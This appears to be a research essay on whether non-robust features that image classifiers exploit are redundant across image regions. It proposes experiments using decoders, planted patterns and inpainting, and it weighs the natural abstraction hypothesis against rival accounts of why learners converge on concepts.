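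Without adversarial training, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The successful attacks also tended to look meaningful to people. When an attack changed an image so that the classifier would assign it to a particular class, recognisable features of that class appeared. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

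Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the classifier was much less robust than it seemed. Its randomness and way of combining predictions had hidden the gradients that standard attacks follow. With attacks designed for this classifier, its accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. If the original result had held up, it would have suggested that fragile features disappear when a network has to use evidence from several scales.

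Zhang and colleagues got these figures from 100 test images per dataset, using models they trained with the published code. They didn't test the larger model behind the original 72%, which wasn't publicly available, or versions with adversarial training. Still, the drop is so large that the multi-resolution design probably provides little protection by itself. Some of the perturbations they found were recognisable, such as one that made a cat look more like a dog, but others weren't. So a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people isn't necessarily robust.

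The design also lets the network rely on patterns that appear only in the full-size copy, since the network receives that copy along with the smaller ones. The added noise makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because the network can still detect a faint pattern by combining evidence from many pixels. The classifier's remaining weaknesses therefore don't show whether fragile features are redundant across scales.

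Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable images of the target class without a robust classifier. They attacked ordinary pre-trained networks, building each perturbation as a sum of changes at several resolutions. Ordinary attacks on the same kinds of network usually produce what looks like noise, so spreading changes across coarse and fine detail seems to favour patterns that people recognise. This may be because networks respond to familiar objects at many scales and to fragile patterns at only a few. But the method also brings the perturbation's balance of coarse and fine detail closer to that of natural images, which could make it look more natural whatever the network has learned.

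## Experiments that would measure redundancy directly

No published study appears to have measured how much uncertainty about a fragile feature remains when only one part of an image is visible. The four experiments proposed below would approach this by reading the feature from regions of growing size, predicting one region's value from another's, resampling patches repeatedly, or testing whether a candidate latent makes regions independent.

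### The closest existing experiments

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*, measured what two views of a CIFAR-10 image both reveal about its class. They trained two networks to predict the class, each from one view, and penalised them for giving different predictions. The redundant information is H(Y) − L, where L is the average loss, in bits, of the best pair of networks that agree. The researchers raised the penalty gradually, because a high penalty at the start can make both networks give the same answer for every image.

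Kleinman and colleagues found that the red and blue colour channels shared the most information about an image's class, left and right crops shared less, and high and low frequencies shared the least. The crops shared more for cars than for other classes because many of the cars face the camera and look symmetrical. The same method would test redundancy if the class were replaced with the value of a fragile feature, but the team applied it to images only with class labels.

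Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, trained networks on separate frequency bands of ImageNet photographs. Every network was more than 60% accurate, including one trained on high frequencies in which people can't recognise the picture. They conclude that the label is highly redundant across bands. However, to estimate the redundant information in CIFAR-10, they treated the data as normally distributed. They then took the smaller of the amounts of information that two bands each carry about the class, which counts two unrelated clues as shared information.

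The amount of redundancy found depends heavily on the measure. In the earlier example of two people who record the same coin toss, the rule that Ramesh and colleagues used gives 0.53 bits of redundant information. The rule from Kleinman and colleagues gives zero if the two predictions must always match, because the records sometimes differ. The redundancy criterion instead uses the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that each record leaves about the toss.

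Nanda, Speicher and colleagues found in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* that any large enough random subset of the neurons in a layer closely resembles the whole layer. But many neurons can respond to the same patch of an image, so this redundancy among neurons doesn't show that different patches share information.

Tests of natural latents themselves have been informal. Wentworth tried a rough version of the theory on a small network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a handwritten digit. Separate areas of the picture responded strongly to the same few directions of change in the list but otherwise responded mostly to different ones, roughly as the theory predicts. He and Lorell later spent three to four months on an image editor meant to change natural latents inside a larger image generator, but it worked poorly and they learned little from it. In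 *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth reports that their main focus has moved on from natural latents and describes no new test on images.

### What a limited decoder can extract

The conditional entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ) describes an observer who can perform any calculation, however difficult. Real experiments have to use a decoder, which is a trained network that predicts Λ from the part Xᵢ. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of entropy for observers of this kind. If V is the set of models that the observer may use, then

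H_V(Λ | Xᵢ) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Λ | Xᵢ) for any model f in V.

Here f(Λ | Xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct value. A model that gives it 90% scores 0.15 bits on that image, while one that gives it 10% scores 3.3 bits. Usable information is the amount by which seeing the part lowers the average score:

I_V(Xᵢ → Λ) = H_V(Λ) − H_V(Λ | Xᵢ).

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. By the ordinary definition, it is as informative as the original text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work that text out. For a reader with limited computing power, it is useless until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore create usable information, although it can't increase ordinary mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about preparing data for a model. In a redundancy test, amplifying the fine detail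 in a patch might help a decoder read a faint pattern that was already present.

Researchers need usable information partly because they can't calculate H(Λ|Xᵢ) for real photographs. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, and standard estimates of mutual information become unreliable with that many. One popular estimator's output can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is easier to estimate if the set of models isn't too complex. The possible error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so using four times as many images halves it.

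Usable information also suits the theory of natural abstractions, which is meant to explain why many learners arrive at the same concepts. Information that no realistic learner could extract would not help explain this.

Enlarging the set of models can only lower the remaining entropy, which equals the ordinary conditional entropy when the set includes every possible model. So apart from sampling error, a decoder's score on new images is never lower than the true uncertainty. A low score is good evidence of redundancy, but a high score could mean that the information is missing or that the decoder failed to find it. To tell these apart, researchers need patterns whose location they already know.

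### Choosing features and planting patterns

A network trained on the shifted-label dataset is a good source of fragile features, because robust features would have led it to the wrong answers on the original test images. Another is a network trained on the high-frequency band that Ramesh and colleagues found unrecognisable. But a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily fragile, so researchers should first attack each candidate and confirm that its robust usefulness is below zero. The high-frequency candidates may also differ from the features ordinary networks use. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on complete photographs and then removed the lower frequencies from the test images, its accuracy fell to 0.1%.

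For comparison, researchers would take robust features of similar usefulness from an adversarially trained network. They would split every feature into "high" and "low" at its median, so that each has 1 bit of entropy. For tests within a class, they would use that class's own median, so that knowing the label would not help predict whether a value is high or low. All the regions should lie on the object, not the background.

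Several details of image processing could create false redundancy. If researchers cover most of a picture with grey, the cover leaves sharp edges that a fragile feature may respond to. Cropping the region and using a network trained on crops, such as a BagNet, is safer. Filtering has to come after cropping, because filtering the whole picture mixes information from neighbouring pixels into each region. Resizing and JPEG compression also mix nearby pixels, so there should be a gap between regions.

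Planted patterns show whether the equipment works. For each image, researchers toss a coin and add a faint wave that starts with either a light or a dark stripe, depending on the result. The latent is the coin toss. They need at least three versions:

- The wave covers the whole image, so every region should reveal the toss.
- The wave covers one patch, so only regions that include this patch should reveal the toss.
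- Two separate tosses determine the waves in two patches, and the latent is whether they match, so neither patch alone should reveal anything.

Researchers comparing a wave that covers the whole image with one confined to a single patch should match their heights rather than their lengths (L2 norms). In a colour image 224 pixels on each side, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a wave with a typical height of one brightness step (1/255) has a length of about 1.5. The same wave in a single 16-by-16 patch has a length of only 0.11. To match the full wave's length, the one-patch wave would have to be 14 times as high, which would probably make it visible.

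Researchers should also plant waves of several heights to find the faintest one the decoder can read. If a fragile feature is fainter than that, the decoder's failure to find it isn't evidence against redundancy. They could also tie the wave to the label, for example by making the two agree in three images out of four. The label would then leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the wave, and a test within classes should recover nearly all of that information from any region.

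### Reading the feature from regions of growing size

The simplest experiment follows the definition of strong redundancy. Researchers would compute the feature from the whole object, then train a decoder to predict from a single region whether the feature's value is high or low. They would repeat this at many positions and for several region sizes, and for each size report H_V(Λ|Xᵢ) for the least informative region. They would run the same test on the robust features and the planted patterns.

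Uncertainty should fall as the region grows even if the feature isn't redundant, because a larger region contains more of the pixels used to compute the feature. To see how large this effect is, suppose the feature is the sum of independent, normally distributed contributions from many patches. The table compares this feature with a two-valued pattern that covers the whole object and has a signal twice as large as the noise in each sixteenth of the object.

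| Share of the object seen | Correct guesses, nothing shared | Entropy left, nothing shared | Entropy left, shared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 58% | 0.97 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 1/4 | 67% | 0.87 bits | less than 0.001 bits |
| 1/2 | 75% | 0.72 bits | less than 0.001 bits |
| 3/4 | 83% | 0.52 bits | less than 0.001 bits |

A curve that falls steeply and then flattens would be evidence for redundancy. A curve close to the third column would be evidence against it, but only if the decoder can read a planted wave of similar strength from the same regions. If robust and non-robust features both leave 0.5 bits at a quarter of the object, the result doesn't distinguish between them.

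Reporting the least informative region creates a small statistical problem. With 10,000 test images, a typical estimate might be off by 0.01 bits, and the highest of 196 such estimates could be nearly 0.03 bits too high by chance. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of images to find the least informative region and another to measure it.

The decoder's size also affects the result. If the remaining entropy still falls when researchers use a larger decoder or more training images, they haven't yet found its lowest value.

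### Predicting one region from another

A low score in that experiment could still come from the label or from pixels that the region and the feature have in common. A stricter experiment removes both explanations. Researchers compute the feature separately in two regions, A and B, that don't overlap. They then train a decoder to predict the value in A from the pixels of B among images of the same class. The quantity measured is

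I_V(X_B → Λ_A | Y) = H_V(Λ_A | Y) − H_V(Λ_A | X_B, Y),

where Λ_A is the feature's value in region A and Y is the class label. This is conditional usable information, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as what one variable adds beyond another. It measures within-class redundancy, the information that parts share beyond the label. Because usable information depends on direction, researchers should also predict B's value from A.

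A result well above zero for distant regions, and similar to the result for robust features, would be evidence of redundancy. A result near zero would be evidence against it if the decoder can still predict robust features and planted waves from one region to another.

The same measurement can test explanations for a positive result. Researchers can give the decoder another property, such as the breed of dog, the camera or the robust features, and check how much information B still adds. The accounts of fragile features considered earlier differ on which of these properties should reduce that amount to zero.

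One useful check for false positives is to pair region A of each image with region B of a different image from the same class. The decoder should then learn nothing, so any information it appears to extract means there is a mistake in the procedure.

The other uses random textures. In *Patch Redundancy in Images*, De Bortoli, Desolneux and colleagues (2019) test whether two patches look more alike than chance would explain. They create random images with the same local texture as a photograph but no objects or long-range arrangement. Similarity between patches counts only if it would be rare in these random images, and the threshold depends on how far apart the patches are. They also tighten the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. This matters here too, because 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, and at a 1% threshold about 191 would seem to share information by chance.

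De Bortoli and colleagues measure whether patches look alike, not whether they share information about a latent. Their random textures would still be a useful baseline. If region B predicts region A equally well in photographs and in the textures made from them, the shared information is probably just the overall mixture of coarse and fine detail.

Researchers could also start with what two regions share instead of with a fragile feature. The method in *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022) trains a network to separate what two images have in common from what is unique to each. Applying it to pairs of regions might reveal shared patterns that no one had thought to test. Researchers could then attack these patterns to see whether any are fragile.

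### Resampling patches with an inpainting model

An inpainting model, which fills in a missing part of a picture using the rest, could carry out the resampling process from Wentworth's older definition on real photographs. Researchers would divide each image into 196 patches, then repeatedly hide a random patch and let the model draw a replacement. After every 196 replacements, they would measure how strongly the feature's current value correlates with its original value among images of the same class.

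As Lang, Chan and Jenner point out, this process is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw examples from a complicated distribution. Redundant information about the starting point takes longer to disappear during sampling, so how slowly a feature fades measures its redundancy.

We can calculate how fast a feature should fade if its patches share no information. One sweep misses about 37% of the patches, because it picks patches at random and repeats some. If the feature is an average over all patches, its correlation with the original value will be 0.37 after one sweep, 0.14 after two and 0.05 after three. A fragile feature that fades much more slowly must be getting some of its value back from the other patches. If it fades at the calculated rate while robust features persist, that is evidence against redundancy, but only if the inpainting model can reproduce faint detail.

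Many inpainting models probably can't reconstruct a pattern too faint to see, because such a pattern has little effect on their training, as with masked image modelling. Some models also compress the picture first, which may remove the pattern from the whole image. Researchers can check for this by running a picture through the model without hiding anything and measuring the feature again.

Planted waves provide a more demanding check. The model must first train on images that contain the waves, or it won't learn to reproduce them. If it then fails to restore a wave that covers every other patch, its failure to restore a fragile feature doesn't show that the feature lacks redundancy. If it restores the wave but not the fragile feature, the feature is probably less redundant than the wave.

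A positive result needs less support. The model receives only the remaining patches, so if it restores the feature's value in pictures it wasn't trained on, those patches must contain information about that value. But this information might come only from the patches next to the gap, which share edges and textures with the missing one. Hiding larger blocks, or a patch and all its neighbours, would show whether distant patches contain it too.

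Each replacement can also leave a faint seam, and these seams may change a fragile feature. Researchers could measure this effect by cutting out a patch and putting the original back using the same blending method. Errors also build up because later replacements rely on earlier ones, so the first few sweeps are the most reliable. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes a related unsolved problem. Even when we know all the information that matters at a distance, sampling a small neighbourhood requires a realistic boundary around it, and Wentworth knows of no general way to produce one.

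### Testing whether a latent makes regions independent

A natural latent must also satisfy mediation. To test this, researchers would choose a candidate latent and measure how much two regions still reveal about each other once its value is known. With more than two regions, they could use the total correlation, which counts all the dependence among them:

H(X₁ | Λ) + … + H(Xₙ | Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ).

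This is zero if the regions are independent given Λ. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) presents a way to estimate total correlation and applies it to 1.2 million image samples, but each sample has only three pixels. For larger regions, researchers would first have to reduce each one to a few numbers, such as the values of several fragile and robust features. This reduction can hide dependence between regions but can't create it.

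A weak decoder makes a feature seem less redundant than it is in a redundancy test, but here it makes a latent seem to mediate better than it does, because it misses dependence between regions. Planted waves can again show whether the method works. If the candidate latent is the class label and the wave is unrelated to the label, the method should find that the regions still share the wave.

Researchers could compare three candidates for what the regions of an image share: the label alone, the label with the robust features, and both of these with the fragile feature. If accounting for the label alone removes the dependence between the fragile values in different regions, the regions share only the class. If the dependence disappears when researchers add the robust features, the fragile pattern is probably a by-product of those features. If it disappears only when they add the fragile feature's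 own value, that would be the best evidence that the feature is part of what the regions share. Researchers could run the same test on the robust values to learn how much dependence normally remains after accounting for the label.

A copy of one region would pass this test, so researchers should also report how well each region determines the latent. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes searching for better candidates by maximising the sum of the latent's mutual information with each part while keeping the latent's own entropy low. This is probably easier to compute than optimising mediation and redundancy directly.

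The theorem from Wentworth and Lorell also provides a check on the results. Suppose two regions share 0.05 bits of information once we know the label and the robust features, and each region leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about a fragile feature. The label and robust features must then leave at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25 bits of uncertainty about the fragile feature. If a decoder given the label and robust features leaves 0.8 bits, either the decoder is too weak or the researchers have missed some of the dependence between the regions.

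### An example with invented figures

This table uses invented figures to show how researchers could interpret the four experiments together. Every feature has two equally common values, and the allowed error for strong redundancy is 0.1 bits.

| Measurement (invented figures) | Fragile feature | Robust feature | Planted wave in every patch | Planted wave in one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy left by the least informative quarter of the object | 0.55 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.04 bits | 1.00 bits |
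| Information from a separate region, same class | 0.35 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.95 bits | 0.00 bits |
| The same, once the robust features are known | 0.08 bits | Not applicable | 0.95 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Correlation with the original value after one sweep of resampling | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The decoder detects the wave that covers every patch and finds no signal where none exists, so the first two rows are reliable for patterns at least as strong as the wave. Both the fragile and the robust feature fail the strong test. The fragile feature's value is 0.55 bits, well below the 0.87 bits we would expect if the patches had nothing in common. The label can't explain all of this difference, because separate regions share 0.35 bits about the feature within each class (second row).

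Most of that shared information disappears once the robust features are known. The remaining 0.08 bits might come from an independent fragile pattern, or from a familiar property that the chosen robust features don't capture. Researchers could try to distinguish these two sources by also giving the decoder the camera, the breed and the lighting as inputs.

The resampling result for the fragile feature is useless in this example. Its correlation of 0.38 looks like a lack of redundancy, but the inpainting model also failed to restore the planted wave, whose correlation should have stayed close to 1. If the wave's correlation had stayed at 0.95 while the fragile feature's fell to 0.38, the result would have been evidence against redundancy, and researchers would have had to explain its conflict with the 0.35 bits in the second row.

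## What passing or failing would show about natural abstractions

Even a clear experimental result would need an argument to connect it to natural abstractions. Two arguments do this, but they lead from the same result to opposite conclusions about the theory. In both, a non-robust feature passes if separate regions of the object share information about it that neither the class label nor the robust features explain. It fails if the regions share no such information and robust features are redundant across the same regions.

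### The exclusion argument

One argument uses the redundancy criterion to rule fragile features out:

1. Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information.
2. Fragile features are not functions of redundant information.
3. Therefore, fragile features are not natural abstractions.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The proposed experiments measure whether a feature is itself redundant, while the premises concern functions of redundant information, but a short calculation connects the two. If every part determines a latent R to within ε bits, it determines any function f(R) at least as well:

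H(f(R) | Xᵢ) ≤ H(R | Xᵢ) ≤ ε.

If some part leaves more than ε bits of uncertainty about a feature, the feature can't be a function of any latent that meets the criterion with error ε. For example, if one region leaves 0.55 bits of uncertainty about a feature, the feature isn't a function of anything that every region determines to within 0.1 bits.

Both premises have to use the same parts and the same ε. If the theory's claim is about large groups of images, failing the test with patches as the parts doesn't contradict it. The test also must not be so strict that it excludes familiar concepts. For example, it would exclude "dog" if the parts included patches of sky.

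No one appears to have tested the premise that fragile features aren't redundant, and the indirect evidence is ambiguous. The premise that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information is also a hypothesis. Lang, Chan and Jenner report that its theoretical support came from two other plausible definitions of an abstraction, either as information that matters at a distance or as the smallest latent that makes the parts independent. Both definitions seemed to lead to functions of redundant information, but the arguments were only sketched. They thought experiments would be better evidence than theorems, but knew of no major experiments as of 2023.

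Wentworth and Lorell have since proved that redundancy is necessary for guaranteed translation. They don't prove that minds will use redundant latents, but they offer two intuitive reasons to expect it. A system with limited capacity should favour the smallest latent that connects its observations, and a system that has to cope with the loss of individual inputs should favour information available from many of them. Neither reason clearly applies to an image classifier that receives every pixel and has the capacity for many features.

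### Why passing would not be enough

Passing the redundancy criterion would not show that a non-robust feature is a natural abstraction, because the theory treats redundancy as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a gear's speed plus three times its temperature is redundant but not natural. A non-robust feature that passed could be a similar mixture, or an artifact of taking the picture, such as camera noise.

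The theory can't yet distinguish these cases. Under the theory, natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, so most learners track speed or temperature rather than one of the endless mixtures of the two. But Lang, Chan and Jenner point out that the mathematics describes all the redundant information at once. When they wrote, no theorem divided that information into separate concepts or showed that such a division exists.

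A pass would therefore remove one reason for excluding non-robust features without showing that they are natural. It would also raise the question of why people don't use them. One answer is that, under the theory, people need not already use every natural abstraction. In Lang, Chan and Jenner's example, someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but can learn it from very few examples.

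Researchers could follow up by amplifying a fragile pattern until it is visible, showing people a few labelled examples, and asking them to sort new ones. If people learned it quickly, the pattern would be like snow to someone who has never seen it, a concept they could learn but had never needed. If they couldn't learn it, that would count against the idea that general learners can acquire one another's abstractions, though not decisively, because the theory makes an exception for concepts too complex for a human brain.

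### The convergence argument

The other argument uses the same untested premise against the theory:

1. Many networks learn similar fragile features.
2. Fragile features are not functions of redundant information.
3. Therefore, many learners converge on something other than redundant information.
4. The theory says that the abstractions many learners converge on are functions of redundant information, so the theory is wrong or incomplete.

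The two arguments conflict because they rely on different descriptions of natural abstractions, both of which are part of the theory. The exclusion argument relies on the description of them as functions of redundant information, and the convergence argument relies on the description of them as the summaries that many different learners would use. If fragile features fail the test, the first description implies that they aren't natural, while the second implies that some natural abstractions aren't redundant. To keep both descriptions, a defender of the theory has to say that the networks that share fragile features are too similar to count as many different learners.

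Some evidence supports this. Non-robust features transfer between several architectures, but mostly among networks trained with labels on similar images, and they are much less useful to networks trained without labels. Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples exploit the faults of a single network, so these examples show no shared features.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested a 2022 claim by Jones and colleagues that adversarially robust networks rely on much the same features, while standard networks don't. Using the method behind Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset, they altered pictures from one class until a network responded almost as it did to pictures from another class. They then gave the altered pictures to a second network and compared the two networks' responses.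 If both networks rely on the same features, their responses should be similar.

On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, more robust networks gave more similar answers for altered pictures. This suggests that networks share robust features more widely than fragile ones, which weakens the convergence argument. However, as in Springer and colleagues' experiment with rebuilt images, the visible content of a picture altered using a standard network may mislead a second network, even if the two share some fragile features.

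On ordinary ImageNet photographs, robust networks' predictions matched one another less often than standard networks' predictions did. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns features into labels, and retraining that layer made the predictions more similar. Networks can therefore have similar internal features and still use them differently, so predictions alone aren't a reliable measure of convergence.

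A defender of the theory could also test redundancy across large groups of images instead of patches, because a non-robust feature that fails the patch test may still pass this one. The networks would then have converged on redundant information. But this test is so easy to pass that the defense saves the theory only by greatly weakening its claim about redundancy.

### Limited data and confused abstractions

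Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis also argue that today's image classifiers are the wrong models to judge it by. They draw on a suggestion by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that very simple models are easy to interpret, but stronger ones lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Models closer to human ability can express those concepts properly, so they become easier to interpret again. Defenders place fragile features in the "valley of confused abstractions" between the simple models and the human-like ones.

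On this defence, classifiers learn fragile features mainly because of their training data. People see objects move and view them from several sides, but a classifier usually learns from still photographs, each with one label. Many boundaries can separate the photographs of two classes, and nothing in the data favours the one a person would draw. Adding more photographs of the same kind might not change this.

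If this is right, fragile features should matter less to learners with better information. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes two encouraging results from adversarial training. In one, attacks on a network trained to read handwritten digits had to make visible changes, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4 or a 7. In the other, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo attacked robust networks with perturbations of length up to 30. For comparison, two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The altered pictures also changed what people reported seeing after viewing them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of length 30 did not.

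However, these networks became more like people because their training changed, not because they received richer pictures. A defender of natural abstractions could answer that adversarial training supplies missing information by teaching the network that small changes don't alter the label. But people chose which changes count as small, so the experiments don't show that a learner would find human concepts from the structure of the world alone.

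The evidence on model size is also unclear. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one reader cited an image classifier with about 20 billion parameters that relied on shape rather than texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. Readers disagreed about whether its size was the reason, and one who attributed the result to size also said that adversarial examples still exist for such models.

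The defence could also be used to explain away every mismatch between networks and people. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say in advance how capable a learner must be, and what data it needs, for its concepts to match ours.

### Shared training pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) offers a different explanation of why learners agree. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they evolved a different shape. Likewise, learners should form similar abstractions when they have similar data, face similar pressures and have few good solutions available. If any of these conditions changed, they could form different abstractions.

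On this view, agreement between similar learners isn't evidence that their shared concept reflects the structure of the world. An image classifier and a person may both recognise apples in ordinary photographs, yet a tiny perturbation can make the classifier label an apple as a toaster. The post's main evidence that design matters is the multi-resolution classifier, whose adversarial examples often made sense to people. However, later attacks showed that it was much less robust than it had seemed.

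The convergence argument is much less of a problem for the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which allows learners to share features that aren't redundant. Networks with similar designs, images and labels could share fragile features for the same reason that sharks and dolphins share a shape, which is that they developed under similar conditions. If fragile features passed the redundancy criterion, redundancy would be one of the reasons for the convergence. The post accepts that natural latents can contribute to convergence in this way, but it doesn't expect them to determine which abstractions every learner uses.

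Several commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubt that its hypothesis differs much from the original natural abstraction hypothesis. One says that the repeated evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two aspects of the same phenomenon, since wings wouldn't keep evolving if physics didn't favour them. Another argues that the important pressures are nearly universal, because every learner has to predict well with limited time and memory. This commenter says the natural abstraction hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if convergence also required the same architecture or training objective.

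Fragile features could help to settle this dispute. All the networks are under pressure to predict accurately with limited resources, whether or not they train with labels. If those pressures were enough to determine which fragile features a network learns, changing the training method should make little difference. The existing experiments suggest that it makes a large difference, which favours the convergent view. However, those experiments used small networks, and the fragile patterns may have been too faint for some methods to reward.

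### Different sensors and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) goes further, arguing that learners agree almost entirely because they are similar, not because the world divides naturally into concepts. If two learners explore the same place, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one, only the first will form the concept "blue". Defenders of the hypothesis would presumably attribute this difference to the cameras, but then the hypothesis applies only to learners with similar sensors.

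The post makes the same point about goals with a game on a board of 36 pixels, each black or white. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. If the player's program has to be short, it will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half" instead of listing what to do at every pixel. Another player scores points for a white outer rim and a black centre, so its program needs different categories for the same board. If the hypothesis covers only learners with the same sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals, it is a very weak claim.

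Fragile features fit this argument well. A classifier receives exact pixel values, while a person can't see a change of one or two brightness steps. Most classifiers are also trained for only one goal, choosing the right label. On this view, passing would mean that people lack the concept for the same reason the black-and-white camera's user lacks "blue". Failing would mean that networks share the feature because they receive the same kind of input and are trained for the same goal.

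A commenter who defends the natural abstraction hypothesis replies that different sensors make convergence harder but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. The commenter accepts that the hypothesis would be false if capable, general-purpose learners with different goals failed to converge. Another commenter points out that if both players shared a board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

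A defender of natural abstractions expects less of narrow systems such as image classifiers. Each should still use some of the natural abstractions, but different systems may use different ones. A fail would therefore count less against the hypothesis, but it would still count, because a feature that isn't redundant shouldn't be among the natural abstractions. The defender could reply that a fragile feature isn't an abstraction. On this account, a learner can always reason correctly about low-level detail, but abstractions let it reason correctly with less computation. A large classifier may have enough capacity to work with the detail directly. This would explain why one network uses fragile features, but not why many networks use the same ones.

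### What each position would conclude

The entries in this table are inferences from the positions above, and "fail" again assumes that robust features pass the same test.

| Position | If fragile features pass | If they fail | Result that would embarrass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstraction theory | They may be natural abstractions that people have never needed | They aren't natural, and the networks that share them are too similar to count as many different learners | Capable learners with different designs, data and goals all rely on features that fail |
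| Limited data and confused abstractions | Some may be real concepts that people could learn, so confusion can't explain all of them | They are poor substitutes that better models and data should replace | The features that fail stay just as important in much more capable learners with richer data |
| Convergent abstraction hypothesis | Redundancy is one of the reasons why networks converge on them | Networks share them because of similar training and design | Learners under very different pressures converge on them anyway |
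| Argument from sensors | People's eyes miss information that a camera records | Networks share them because their inputs and goals are alike | Learners with different sensors and goals still form the same concepts |

Either result is compatible with every position, so a redundancy test alone would change few people's minds. Suppose someone thinks the natural abstraction theory and a rival theory are equally likely. They give non-robust features a 70% chance of failing the test if the natural abstraction theory is true, and a 50% chance if the rival is true. If the features fail, this person's confidence in the natural abstraction theory should rise only from 50% to about 58%.

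The results in the last column are more informative because they also depend on which learners use the feature. Researchers could therefore test the same fragile features both for redundancy and for use by learners with different training methods, sensors and goals. If a feature failed the redundancy test but all of these learners used it, that would be strong evidence against the Redundant Information Hypothesis. If only networks with similar training used the features that failed, while a much wider range of learners used the ones that passed, that would confirm a prediction that the hypothesis makes and its rivals don't.
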